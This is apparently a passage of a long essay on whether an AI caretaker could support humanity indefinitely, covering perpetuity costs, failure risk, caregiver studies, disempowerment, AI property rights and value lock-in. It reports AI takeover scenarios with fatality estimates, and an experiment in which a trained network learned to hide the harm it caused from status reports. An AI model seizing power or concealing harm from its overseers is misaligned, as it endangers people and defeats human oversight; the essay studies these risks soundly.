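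Even if Jonas was right about the value of newcomers, death is a harmful way to make room for them. Fixed terms of office could open up posts, and taxes on large fortunes could spread property, without anyone having to die. Hospitals already treat judges for cancer even though letting them die would open posts for younger lawyers. Making room for new children is harder, since a planet with limited room cannot support both very long lives and many births forever.

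John Harris, a philosopher who generally favours longer lives, considered a much harsher solution in *Intimations of Immortality* (2000). A society could decide how long each generation should live, help as many people as possible to reach that age in good health, and then make sure they died, perhaps through suicide, euthanasia or cells programmed to start aging again. Harris called this "generational cleansing" and recognised how hard it would be to justify. The policy would restore an expected end to life, when children would usually stop supporting their parents and inherit their property. But the authorities would have to kill healthy people who wanted to live, or pressure them into dying.

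John K. Davis, who defends life extension in *New Methuselahs* (2018), thinks societies can deal with crowding by limiting births instead. They could offer the treatment only to people who agree to have few children or none. Nobody would have to die to make room, and people who wanted larger families could refuse the treatment. The timing of births would matter as well as the number. If couples each had two children in their thirties, births might stay near 100 million a year. At a death rate of 0.07%, the population would then climb towards 140 billion before deaths caught up with births.

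Davis also replies to the objection that only the rich could afford the treatment. People who missed out would have a real complaint, since they would watch others live for centuries and might feel worse about their own deaths. But they would live about as long as they would have anyway, while those who got the treatment would gain hundreds of years. Davis therefore thinks a ban would take away far more than it protected, and that governments should instead help more people afford the treatment. This reply is weaker if long-lived owners use their wealth to take over the government, as Swift feared, because people without the treatment would then lose something they already had.

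Jonas's argument gives individuals, but not humanity as a whole, a reason to leave. As long as people have children, newcomers keep arriving and seeing the world for the first time. Someone who wants AI to take humanity's place could answer that new AI systems are newcomers too, and that humans use land and energy these systems need. But humans would have to leave for that reason only if there weren't enough land and energy for both, which depends on how much humans need.

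## What would it cost to support humanity without an end date?

An endless series of payments can have a finite cost. A $1 million fund that earns 3% a year can pay for $30,000 of care every year, for as long as anyone needs it, without shrinking. A family could pay for five years of the same care with only about $137,000, because it could spend the fund itself as well as the interest. Endless care therefore costs about seven times as much as five years of care.

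Economists use the term present value for the sum that would cover a series of future payments if somebody invested it today. Let C be the yearly cost of care and r the rate of return, and suppose the first payment falls due in a year. A payment due in t years needs only C/(1+r)^t today, because the money grows in the meantime. Adding up T years of payments gives:

C(1 − (1+r)^−T)/r

As T gets larger, (1+r)^−T shrinks towards zero and the total approaches C/r, the value of a perpetuity (a stream of payments that never ends). At a return of 3%, five years of care cost 4.58C and a perpetuity costs 33.3C. The first hundred years account for 95% of the perpetuity's cost, so a fund large enough to support humanity for a century is nearly large enough to support it forever.

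### Costs that keep growing

If the yearly cost grows at a rate g, endless care has a present value of C/(r − g), as long as g is below r. With r at 3%, the total is 50C when costs grow by 1% a year, 100C at 2%, and 1,000C at 2.9%. When costs also grow by 3%, every payment has the same present value, so the total is infinite.

A wrong guess about cost growth matters much less for bounded care than for care promised forever. If costs grew at 3%, a family's five years of care would come to 4.85C instead of 4.58C.

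A growing population would raise the cost, but how much depends on how it grows. If people stopped dying but still had 100 million children a year, population growth would slow from 1.25% in the first year to less than 0.1% a year after a thousand years, because the same number of births would add to an ever larger total. If C is the yearly cost of supporting the first eight billion, supporting all these people forever would cost about 47C, only about 40% more than supporting a steady population. Growth by a constant percentage is far more expensive. If the population grew by 1% a year and the cost per person by 2%, the total yearly cost would grow by slightly more than 3% a year, and no finite fund earning 3% could cover it.

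The cost per person could rise if the caretaker kept improving people's lives, for example by offering every new medical treatment. It could also rise without anyone living better, if AI systems competed for the same land and energy and drove up the price of growing food.

No economy could grow by 3% a year forever, since after a thousand years it would be almost 7 trillion times as large. Returns and cost growth would both have to fall eventually, and nobody knows which would fall first. The formula C/(r − g) is therefore only as reliable as the guess that r will stay above g.

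### A payer who does not die

The 3% return also affects how much weight the payer gives to the distant future. An AI's invested money grows like anyone else's, so long as good investments remain. But people also care less about bills they will not live to pay. A 60-year-old daughter need not worry about a cost due in 80 years, while an AI that did not die would have to pay it. Some people also simply prefer to enjoy things now and pay later. In 1928 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued that such impatience has no ethical justification, though many economists still include some of it in their models.

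If supporting humans cost an AI C a year forever, the present value of that cost would be 100C at a discount rate of 1% a year, 1,000C at 0.1%, and infinite with no discounting. But an AI that didn't discount its future costs presumably wouldn't discount its future income either. If support took 1% of its income every year, it would take 1% of its total income however long the AI lasted, so for such an AI this share is a better measure of the burden than the total cost.

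At a discount rate of 20%, care forever would cost an impatient AI only 5C, but the AI might object to the delay at the start. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a case where AI systems seize power against their developers' wishes and then build industry as fast as they can. Keeping humans alive would probably slow them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A patient AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, but an AI that cared mainly about the next few years might regard even a month as too long.

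### A fixed standard or a fixed share

Anyone promising to support humanity forever would have to say what determines the amount of support. They could promise a fixed standard of living, with the same food, housing and medicine always provided, or a fixed share of everything the economy produces.

Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year and grows 3% annually, while the human population stays the same. Support starts at 10 units under both promises.

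| Years from now | Total output | Fixed standard: cost | Fixed standard: share of output | Fixed share: cost | Fixed share: share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 25 | 209 | 10 | 4.8% | 21 | 10% |
| 50 | 438 | 10 | 2.3% | 44 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,922 | 10 | 0.5% | 192 | 10% |

After a century, the fixed standard would take 0.5% of output, while the fixed share would give people 19 times as much as at the start. With a return of 5%, the fixed standard would cost 200 units in present value, or 4% of the value of all future output. The fixed share would cost 500 units, or 10%. If the return were only 3%, the fixed share would have an infinite present value, but so would the 90% that the AI kept.

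A family looking after a parent for five years hardly needs to choose between these promises. At 3% growth, output rises by 16% over five years, so a parent whose standard of living stayed the same would fall only a little behind. Over a century, people with a fixed standard would fall very far behind. They would be no poorer than their great-grandparents, but they might die of diseases that the caretaker had learned to cure and could easily afford to treat. A fixed share would prevent this, but it would require the AI to give up more each year to people who contributed little to the growth. A caretaker could also promise a standard that rises more slowly than output. If it rose by 1% a year, support would reach 27 units after a century, or 1.4% of output.

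### Whether a tiny share would be spared

An AI would not leave humanity its share just because the share is very small, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, though people often conclude that it would. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he imagines a superintelligent AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or roughly one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't give a stranger the $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

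Humans might hope to trade for the sunlight instead, but an AI could have a use for it that it valued more than anything humans could offer. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Similarly, people with cars found that many horses were no longer worth the cost of feeding.

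Supporting humanity would take little energy, and Yudkowsky's essay does not claim otherwise. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people would need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore support them even in a much smaller solar system, but Yudkowsky argues that the solar system's size gives an AI no reason to want this.

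Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, had already argued in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a very slight concern for humans could be enough for an AI to spare them. Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had written that an indifferent AI would use up the Sun and the living world for energy, and might also want to stop humans from building a rival. Christiano replied that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting nature, and even on respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI shaped by training on human behaviour might have many small concerns too, and Christiano thinks nobody understands AI psychology well enough to rule this out.

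Arnault's own giving fits this argument fairly well. A reader commenting on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* on the forum LessWrong put his charitable giving at around $100 million. That is about 0.06% of his $170 billion fortune, a share more than a million times larger than Earth's share of the Sun's light. But he gave to causes he chose, not to every stranger who might ask for $77. Another reader answered that humans would be asking for only one Earth, which they already have, and that Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. A third imagined a future AI pointing out that every earlier AI model could ask for its own Earth.

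Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care a little about humans without devoting even a few resources to what humans want. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe ways in which slight concern could go wrong. An AI might alter people to suit its tastes, as humans might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish to destroy humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In an exchange with Soares, Christiano said that a person trying to help a weaker species would normally ask what it wanted and stop if it hated the help. Decent people behave this way, but whether an AI would do the same depends on the kind of concern it has, which we can't infer from how few resources helping would take.

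A slight concern for people might also be too weak to keep them alive. An AI willing to pay only a dollar to save someone would let that person die if breathable air had become expensive. Christiano's main worry is conflict between AI systems. Together they would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but one of them might lose most of its share if a rival used those days to get ahead. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Redwood Research's notes give only about a 70% chance that small motives to keep people alive would exist and be enough to do so through the industrial expansion. Allowing for other dangers, such as violence during the takeover, Greenblatt estimates that half of all people would die and that humanity would have a 25% chance of extinction. He makes clear that these figures are guesses, and they apply to AI systems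 that seized power, not to ones that people had successfully taught to care.

A caretaker AI would already want to support humans, so the small amount of resources needed counts strongly in its favour. Carl Shulman, who agrees with most of Christiano's comment, suggested in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI would have enough resources to give each person several superintelligent guards. The guards could help run a human "retirement home" and make sure that nobody in it built a dangerous rival. However, many people would object to living there under guard.

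### Other minds that could use the same energy

Even if the caretaker could easily spare the energy, somebody else might have a better claim to it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AI systems whose interests matter morally, as a person's do. In one of its examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten of these digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy for eight billion humans could support 960 billion digital minds. Those minds would miss out every year that humanity lasted, and the loss would not matter less for being in the distant future.

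Digital minds might also gain more well-being from each year. Computers could run them thousands of times faster than a human brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into one. Their designers could remove the boredom that makes human pleasures fade. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. If the only aim were to produce as much well-being as possible, all resources should go to super-beneficiaries, and humans should be left to die once they were no longer useful.

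Few people accept that conclusion, but ordinary ideas of fairness could cause problems too. Suppose a government gave everyone a basic income and digital minds had an equal right to it. They could copy themselves so quickly that the money would soon run out, and an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spent the money wherever it did the most good, it would give a digital mind another year of life before it gave a human another day. If each had a vote, digital minds would also soon have most of the votes.

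David Mathers replies in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people think this wrongs everyone else. Governments could pay humans more for the same reason. This addresses the size of each payment but not the number of claimants, which could still grow without limit. To address that, Shulman and Bostrom suggest restricting how fast digital minds may copy themselves. They point out that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. Applying the same rule to digital minds would not single them out unfairly.

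Estimates of how soon this might matter vary widely. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, many of them virtual friends and personal assistants. Shiller, who has elsewhere argued for replacement, counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, so they might feel nothing. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computers that do have experiences. The median answers gave a 50% chance that such minds would exist by 2050 and suggested that, within five years of the first one, they might together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans. Most of the experts doubted that super-beneficiaries, defined as minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity, would contribute much in the first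 ten years. People who take digital minds seriously were probably overrepresented in the survey, so its estimates may be too high.

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could flourish without humans having to disappear. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would consider the last option about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Most humans might consider it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy enormously larger. People who disagree about whose welfare matters most could therefore accept it as a compromise.

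Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain the 90% figure. They presumably mean that extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich, but then the figure depends on how large the economy becomes. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, 0.01% of its output would be 100 times what the world produces now. If it grew only a hundredfold, 0.01% would be a hundredth of present output, and many people would starve. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold for that share to match present output, which would take about 312 years at 3% annual growth. A sensible compromise would therefore guarantee humans a decent standard of living first, and switch to a small fixed share once that share was worth more.

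Shulman and Bostrom defend setting something aside for humans by noting that most people already accept protecting groups that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Taxpayers may support the elderly because they expect to grow old themselves, but the protection of rhinos shows that people also pay to preserve others whose place they will never take, though they have let many other species die out.

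The compromise would last longer if the digital minds agreed with it, whether or not law and property rights protected the humans' share. Shulman and Bostrom therefore ask whether people may design new minds to want humans to keep their share. Parents already teach their children filial piety, but many people would object to parents editing a child's genes to guarantee it. Shulman and Bostrom think designing a digital mind may be different, because its makers have to give it some preferences and might as well choose good ones. They also hope makers could add respect for humans without causing the mind inner conflict. But a mind designed to be reliably content with the arrangement might never be able to decide that humans ask too much of it, even though a daughter taught filial piety can still decide that about her parents.

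## Can care last indefinitely without failing?

Care that a society can easily afford may still collapse, and over a long period even a small chance of collapse adds up. The annual failure risk is the chance that care in place at the start of a year collapses, or that the carer withdraws it, before the year ends. If this risk is 1% every year, care has a 95% chance (0.99^5) of lasting five years, a 37% chance of lasting 100 years, and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A risk that a family would hardly notice while caring for a parent would therefore almost certainly leave humanity without its carer within 1,000 years.

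Reducing the yearly risk of failure to a lower but constant level only delays failure. At 0.1% a year, care lasts ten times as long on average as it does at 1%, but it still eventually fails. Care has a real chance of never failing only if the risk keeps falling, and does so fast enough.

| Annual failure risk | Survives 5 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
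| Always 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1/100, then 1/101, then 1/102, and so on | 95% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1%, then falling by 5% of itself each year | 96% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the third row the annual risk falls towards zero, but so does the chance that care is still in place, which after N years is 99/(99 + N). In the last row that chance settles at 82%. The sum of all the annual risks determines whether the chance falls to zero. The sum grows without limit in the third row, but in the last row it comes to 0.01/0.05, or 20%, however long humanity lasts, so the chance of never failing is about e^−0.2, or 82%. Half of the 20% falls in the first 14 years, so a caretaker whose risk fell this quickly would face most of its danger early.

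Something outside the caretaker's control might stop the yearly risk of failure from falling below a certain level. If that level were one in a million, care would last about a million years on average, roughly three times as long as our species has existed.

This simple model treats every failure as final, but people can sometimes restore care. If care collapsed once a century on average and took ten years to rebuild, people would have it 91% of the time. Nobody can recover from extinction, though, and if one collapse in ten killed everyone, humanity would last about 1,100 years on average.

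The model also assumes that people know the yearly risk of failure. Someone who thought it equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% would give care a 45% chance of lasting 1,000 years, almost all of it from the lower risk. Using the average of the two risks for every year would give only 0.6%. Each century without failure would also be evidence that the risk had been low all along.

If humanity had a single caretaker, its failure would affect everyone at once. If a thousand families each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, about ten will fail, and neighbours or the state can step in. If one AI system supports eight billion people and it fails, there may be nobody left to step in.

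Humanity would face dangers without a caretaker too. Suppose wars, diseases and asteroids gave it a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, and a caretaker AI cut this to 0.05% but had a 1% chance of failing each year. If one in ten failures caused extinction, the total risk would be 0.15% a year, and people would still be safer with the AI. That could change if people forgot how to run farms and hospitals, because more of the failures would then cause extinction.

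### Does caring wear people out?

Researchers have two main theories of how caring affects carers over time. The wear-and-tear hypothesis holds that strain accumulates, so carers' mental health worsens the longer they continue. The adaptation hypothesis holds that the start is hardest and that carers recover as they get used to the work. If the wear-and-tear hypothesis were generally true, a carer's risk of failing would rise each year, and no carer like us could keep going indefinitely.

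*Informal caregiving patterns and trajectories of psychological distress* (Lacey, McMunn and Webb, 2018) tested both theories on 9,368 people in the UK Household Longitudinal Study, which interviews the same people every year. None was caring for anyone at the first interview. At each of seven interviews, they answered 12 questions on matters such as sleep, strain and concentration, which gave a distress score from 0 to 36. Women who went on to care for three years or more scored 0.48 points higher when they started caring than women who never cared, and the gap did not change after that. Among men, caring made no measurable difference.

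This fits neither theory, since the women neither got worse nor recovered. The gap was also small. Lacey and colleagues suggest that some women may have been helping for a while before they thought of themselves as carers, in which case the survey would have missed the start of their caring. It also covered only people who answered every year, and they tend to be healthier than those who drop out.

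In *Older caregivers' depressive symptomatology over time*, Agapitos, Muniz-Terrera and Robitaille (2024) followed 13,987 carers aged 50 or over in Europe and Israel for up to eight years. On average, the carers' depressive symptoms fell at first and then levelled off. Much of this apparent adaptation may be relief at having stopped caring, because 80% of the carers reported caring at only one survey, and the fall came at least partly from them. Symptoms stayed level among people who were still caring at the next survey and among those who cared on and off. By the fourth survey the researchers had scores for 18% of the original group, and only 375 people were still caring, so the study gives little information about very long care.

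Dementia care is harder because the person's needs keep growing. In *Factors associated with subjective burden among informal caregivers* (Steinsheim, Malmedal and colleagues, 2023), 540 Norwegians looking after someone with dementia at home rated their burden on a scale from 0 to 60. Those who had been caring for six years or more scored 3.4 points higher than those who had been caring for two years or less. When Steinsheim and colleagues adjusted for the severity of the dementia, the amount of help needed, the carer's health and about 20 other factors, the difference became −0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

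One explanation is that the illness wears carers out, rather than the number of years they spend caring. However, the adjustment also removed differences in carers' anxiety and depression, which long care may cause. The survey also missed people who had found caring unbearable and moved their relative into a nursing home. Among the carers who remained, those who helped every day scored 4.8 points higher than those who helped once a week or less, even after the adjustment.

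The three studies give little sign that time alone exhausts carers over a few years. Heavy needs and a lack of breaks seem to matter more. Both would be less of a problem for a caretaker AI, which might not tire at all and could share the work among many copies. A steady population also does not become more disabled each year, as a person with dementia does. But people also stop caring for reasons unrelated to exhaustion. For example, a son may take a job abroad or marry someone who dislikes his mother. An AI's care could similarly end if its goals changed, rivals pushed it aside, or the society around it no longer had a reason to support humans.

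### Goals that change

A daughter who starts caring for her father at 55 will be much the same person at 60. Reser expects a human-level AI to redesign itself many times, and its concern for humans would have to survive every redesign. If a new system took over every six months and each handover had a 99.9% chance of preserving that concern, the concern would have an 82% chance of lasting 100 years and a 14% chance of lasting 1,000.

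An AI that cared about people would have good reason to improve on those odds, because it would want its successor to care about them too. A father who loves his disabled son chooses the boy's next guardian carefully for the same reason. The AI could test each new system before handing over to it, and keep the old one running in case something went wrong. This gives AI an advantage over human dynasties, which cannot design their heirs.

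The tests might still miss a slow change. Suppose the first system aims to keep people healthy, free and happy, the tenth gives freedom a little less weight, and the hundredth aims only to keep them safe. Each might look acceptable by the standards of the one before it. Comparing every new system with the first would catch the change, if somebody could still tell what a far more capable system was really aiming for.

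Competition could select against care even if no AI system's values ever changed. Moravec thought that the laws built into robot companies would weaken over time, and an AI that spends nothing on humans has more left to spend on growth. Suppose two AI systems start at equal size, and one reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends 1% of its income on humans and grows by 2.97%. After 1,000 years, the one that spends on humans would still hold 43% of their combined wealth. It would lose ground even more slowly if it promised people a fixed standard of living, because the cost would become a smaller share of its income. Care that takes so little of a system's income could therefore survive peaceful competition for a very long time. War is more dangerous, because the caring system could lose everything if its rival had a small advantage at the wrong moment.

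### When nobody needs human work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI system plotting against them. Voting and shopping give people some control over governments and companies, but the paper suggests that these institutions' dependence on human work may do more to make them serve people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which encouraged them to build schools and extend the vote. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to attack a crowd.

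If AI did all this work, states and companies would no longer depend on people to do it. Part of this effect is already visible in some countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments need little tax from citizens and so can give less weight to what citizens want. Companies and states that kept humans in charge out of loyalty would fall behind those that did not. The economy as a whole could serve people less and less even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

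Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer steer the economy or the government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them. Relative disempowerment is a form of control succession, in which AI comes to make the decisions that shape the future. It could last for centuries without anyone going hungry, but people would have few ways to stop it from becoming absolute.

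The usual remedy is for governments to tax AI companies and share out the money. This would feed people, but it would make them depend on the state just when it had stopped needing them. In today's welfare states, workers pay for the pensions of people who no longer work, and those workers can threaten to stop paying. People living entirely on payments from AI profits could not make that threat.

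Retired people do little paid work but keep their pensions, partly because they can vote, their children love them, and younger workers expect to retire too. A caretaker AI that loved people could take the place of the children. In an economy of indifferent AI systems, people would have only their votes to protect them, and those would count for little if officials and police were also AI systems that ignored election results.

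*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* rely on uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause could give voters time to notice what was happening and change the law. That is a good reason to doubt any particular timetable, but a 50-year pause would only postpone the problem unless people used the time to solve it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for solving it.

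### Would property rights protect people?

People who could no longer earn wages might still own property. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Someone who moves abroad at 65 needs the locals to obey the law and leave her savings alone, but she doesn't need them to share her values or want her skills. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their investments for a very long time if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

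Property also suits a population that renews itself, because a child can inherit her grandmother's shares but not her grandmother's claim to a grandson's care. But some families would sell their shares or lose them to a cleverer trader, and their children would start with nothing. A common fund that nobody could sell would protect those children better.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that powerful AI systems would respect the property of humans they could easily rob, because robbing them would make every AI fear that it might be next. Alaska, excluding what the federal government owns there, is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution, take everything and win any war that followed. They leave it alone partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly, Assadi thinks, because nobody would trust American property rights afterwards.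 When the Bolsheviks seized Russian industry and peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed, and Lenin soon had to retreat from the policy.

Assadi therefore wants to give AI systems property of their own. An AI without rights has less to lose from a revolt. Assadi hopes that AIs with property would come to rely on the property system and would not want to damage it by stealing from humans or killing them (interview on the podcast AXRP, 2026).

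Assadi describes three cases in which this protection would fail. A single AI more powerful than everyone else would have no one to fear. AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly would not need property law to keep the peace among themselves. AI systems might also agree on a rule that protected only AI property. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of AI suddenly becoming far more capable by improving its own software, which could produce the first case, at 5–10%. In Assadi's view, the clearest historical example of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out is Tasmania, where Europeans with a huge technological lead met a small, isolated people. The Europeans killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi expects gradual change to be safer, since AI systems would then develop inside mixed organisations, under the same laws that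 apply to businesses as different in size as Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib also propose rights for AI, but they rely more on trade. In a discussion of their *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they point out that manufacturing's share of the economy shrank in the 20th century as factories became more productive. In the same way, tasks that machines cannot do might become a larger share of the economy and keep human workers valuable. A reader replies that every task can be automated in the long run. Once a new AI on new hardware could do any job for less than a human needs to live on, trade would no longer protect people. Assadi's argument avoids this weakness because it applies even to people who live entirely on their investments.

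*On Owning Galaxies* argues that it would be very strange if property rights survived the arrival of superintelligent AI. It describes them as "entries in government databases that are already routinely ignored". One reader replies that they might survive if AI systems keep following the instructions of the companies that make them, as they mostly do now. But property would then depend on training and on the companies, rather than on the AI systems' own interests.

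Property law can also harm people without anyone breaking it. If AI systems set the taxes, they could tax land at a rate that data centres could pay but families could not. Assadi could reply that poorer AI systems would fear the same tax. That is true while AI systems are uncertain about their own future, but they could also exempt themselves from the tax.

Assadi's case is strongest where many AI systems of similar power depend on one legal system. That arrangement might last for decades, which would be long enough for Hanson's retired emigrant, who has about 20 years to live. Humanity would need it to last through every later change in technology and power. It would fail if, even once, an AI became dominant or AI systems agreed to exclude humans.

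### Can training make care last?

If outside pressures cannot guarantee care, it must depend more on the caretaker's own concern for people. Researchers have begun to test whether training can produce lasting concern, but so far only in small experiments.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Csaba Balogh reverses the roles in Hinton's suggestion and asks whether one neural network can raise another to care. The "child" network lives in a tiny simulated world where a few people sometimes get thirsty. It has two steps to bring each thirsty person water, which may be clean or poisoned. It can also replace the water, or ignore everyone and earn points on its own task. The "mother" network judges the child's choices during training and is absent afterward.

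The child has one part that seeks points and another that scores how acceptable each action is for the person affected, including the action's later consequences. The second part sorts every choice into one of 27 types, such as the child doing its own task while someone waits with one step left. A veto then blocks unacceptable actions before the first part chooses among the rest, so points cannot outweigh it. In five runs, Balogh removed the mother, added new people and raised the basic reward for the child's own task from 2 points to 60, and the child caused only unavoidable harm.

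Balogh then mixed in a false teacher that always approved. When it supplied up to 37.5% of the training signal, the care scores still ruled out every harmful choice for 1,500 rounds of training. At 40%, the protection failed after 27 rounds, and at 55%, it failed after 11. A caretaker AI that learned from many sources might therefore tolerate some bad advice, but the margin in this example is not large.

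In a harder test, the child's internal representation could change as it learned something new. Balogh trained the child to treat harmless and harmful words as more alike, but accepted a change only if the child could still make all the required judgements with a safe margin. In one run, this rule rejected 72 of 120 proposed changes. Afterwards, the protected networks completed 486 test episodes without avoidable harm, and never said the harmful word in the 270 that involved speech. Without the rule, some networks blocked every action in many situations, and another allowed harmful speech.

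These results depend on the harmful outcomes being fixed in advance and on the child being unable to alter the veto or the rule for accepting changes. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto and the rule. Raising the reward tests the effect of greater temptation but not of greater intelligence. Even small additions to the world can cause problems. If two people ask for water at once, for example, the old 27 types no longer separate safe choices from unsafe ones. An earlier test did not meet the criteria Balogh had set beforehand, partly because two of them were badly chosen and partly because one run in five kept causing avoidable harm.

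Another experiment gave the child a way to hide what it had done. When Balogh trained it on reports of how people were doing, it learned to hide almost constantly. It caused 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm while the reports showed none. A version trained on people's actual condition did not do this. Over thousands of years, a caretaker AI would probably come to control most of the information about how people were doing, so people would need a check that the AI could not tamper with.

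Language models are far more complicated than these networks. A language model would first have to work out from ordinary words who needs help and how an action would affect them. Balogh leaves open whether large models sort situations in the way the guarantees require. Balogh also cites experiments in which Cloud and colleagues trained one language model on another's outputs. The second model could pick up a trait of the first even when the outputs were only number sequences or unrelated code, but only if the two models shared a base model or already behaved alike. Misaligned behaviour has spread in the same way. A caretaker AI might therefore pass its concern for people, and also its faults, to a similar successor without trying to. A successor of a different kind might inherit neither.

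An AI caretaker that lasted for centuries would also keep meeting situations nobody foresaw when training it, while a grown child looking after a parent for five years can manage with habits that fit one household.

### Stability and its price

The best argument that care could last a very long time is that AI could remove many of the reasons human institutions change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. Such an institution would have to preserve a record of its goals, carry them out faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting it. Past institutions have been unstable for reasons that include foreign intervention, the aging and death of the people in charge, and new technologies or social changes that favour new values. An AI caretaker need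 not age or die, so it would avoid the second of these problems. It would then have the same advantage over a human carer that humanity has over a single parent, which is the lack of a natural lifespan.

Preserving the record is the easiest part, because computers can compare copies. Suppose an AI keeps 11 copies of its original goals, each with a 1% chance of damage in a year, and repairs them annually by majority vote. The goals are lost only if six or more copies are damaged in the same year, which has a chance of about one in two billion if the damage to each copy is independent. The same method could protect whole AI systems, with stored originals checking what their successors do. But voting can't detect a flaw that was in every copy from the start.

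A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that anyone who fixes their goals forever, as a caretaker AI might, will lose to rivals who can still adapt, because redesigning oneself and creating new kinds of beings is like a faster form of evolution. The essay itself, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a case where they would not lose. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds one at the start could keep it indefinitely. A caretaker AI can also change its methods without changing its goals, as a hospital can adopt new drugs and still aim to cure people. The reader's objection is therefore strongest where the care itself takes a lot of resources or gets in the way of winning a war.

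Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability is possible, not that it would be good. A doctor who gives an old man the wrong medicine harms him for at most a few years. A caretaker AI that had fixed its ideas of good medicine and a good society in 1800 would still be bleeding its patients and might still be protecting slavery. Balogh found the same problem on a tiny scale. The version of the network with the firmest guarantees preserved a wrong set of judgements just as well as a right one, and it lacked an earlier version's ability to repair mistakes. Balogh leaves open whether one learning rule could both preserve judgements and repair mistakes without an outside checker.

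People could keep the power to correct their AI caretaker, but somebody might misuse it. A future government could vote to drop care for a minority, or a rival AI could persuade voters that they no longer needed any. If this added a constant 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of failure, the care would last no more than 1,000 years on average, however reliable the AI was. One compromise would be to make a few promises permanent, such as keeping people alive and letting them leave, and allow everything else to change. The permanent promises would need careful wording, because a promise to keep people alive could one day force treatment on someone who wanted to die.

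## How does the aim of care change when there is no last day?

A daughter looking after a 92-year-old father with advanced dementia may reasonably let him have ice cream for breakfast. He enjoys it, and he probably won't live long enough to benefit much from a healthier diet. She hides the car keys, manages his bank account and doesn't try to teach him to use a new phone. Treating her ten-year-old son the same way would harm him.

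The father receives comfort-centered care, which puts ease and safety first. The son needs development-centered care, which builds a person's abilities even when this takes effort or some risk. The choice between them depends partly on how long the person has left to live. Suppose six weeks of painful exercises would help someone walk, and each later year of walking better would make up for one week of the pain. The benefit would take six years to make up for all the pain, so the exercises would make sense for a woman of 30 but not for a man with two years to live. The case for hard work gets weaker as death approaches, though some old people do recover lost abilities, and good carers help them do so.

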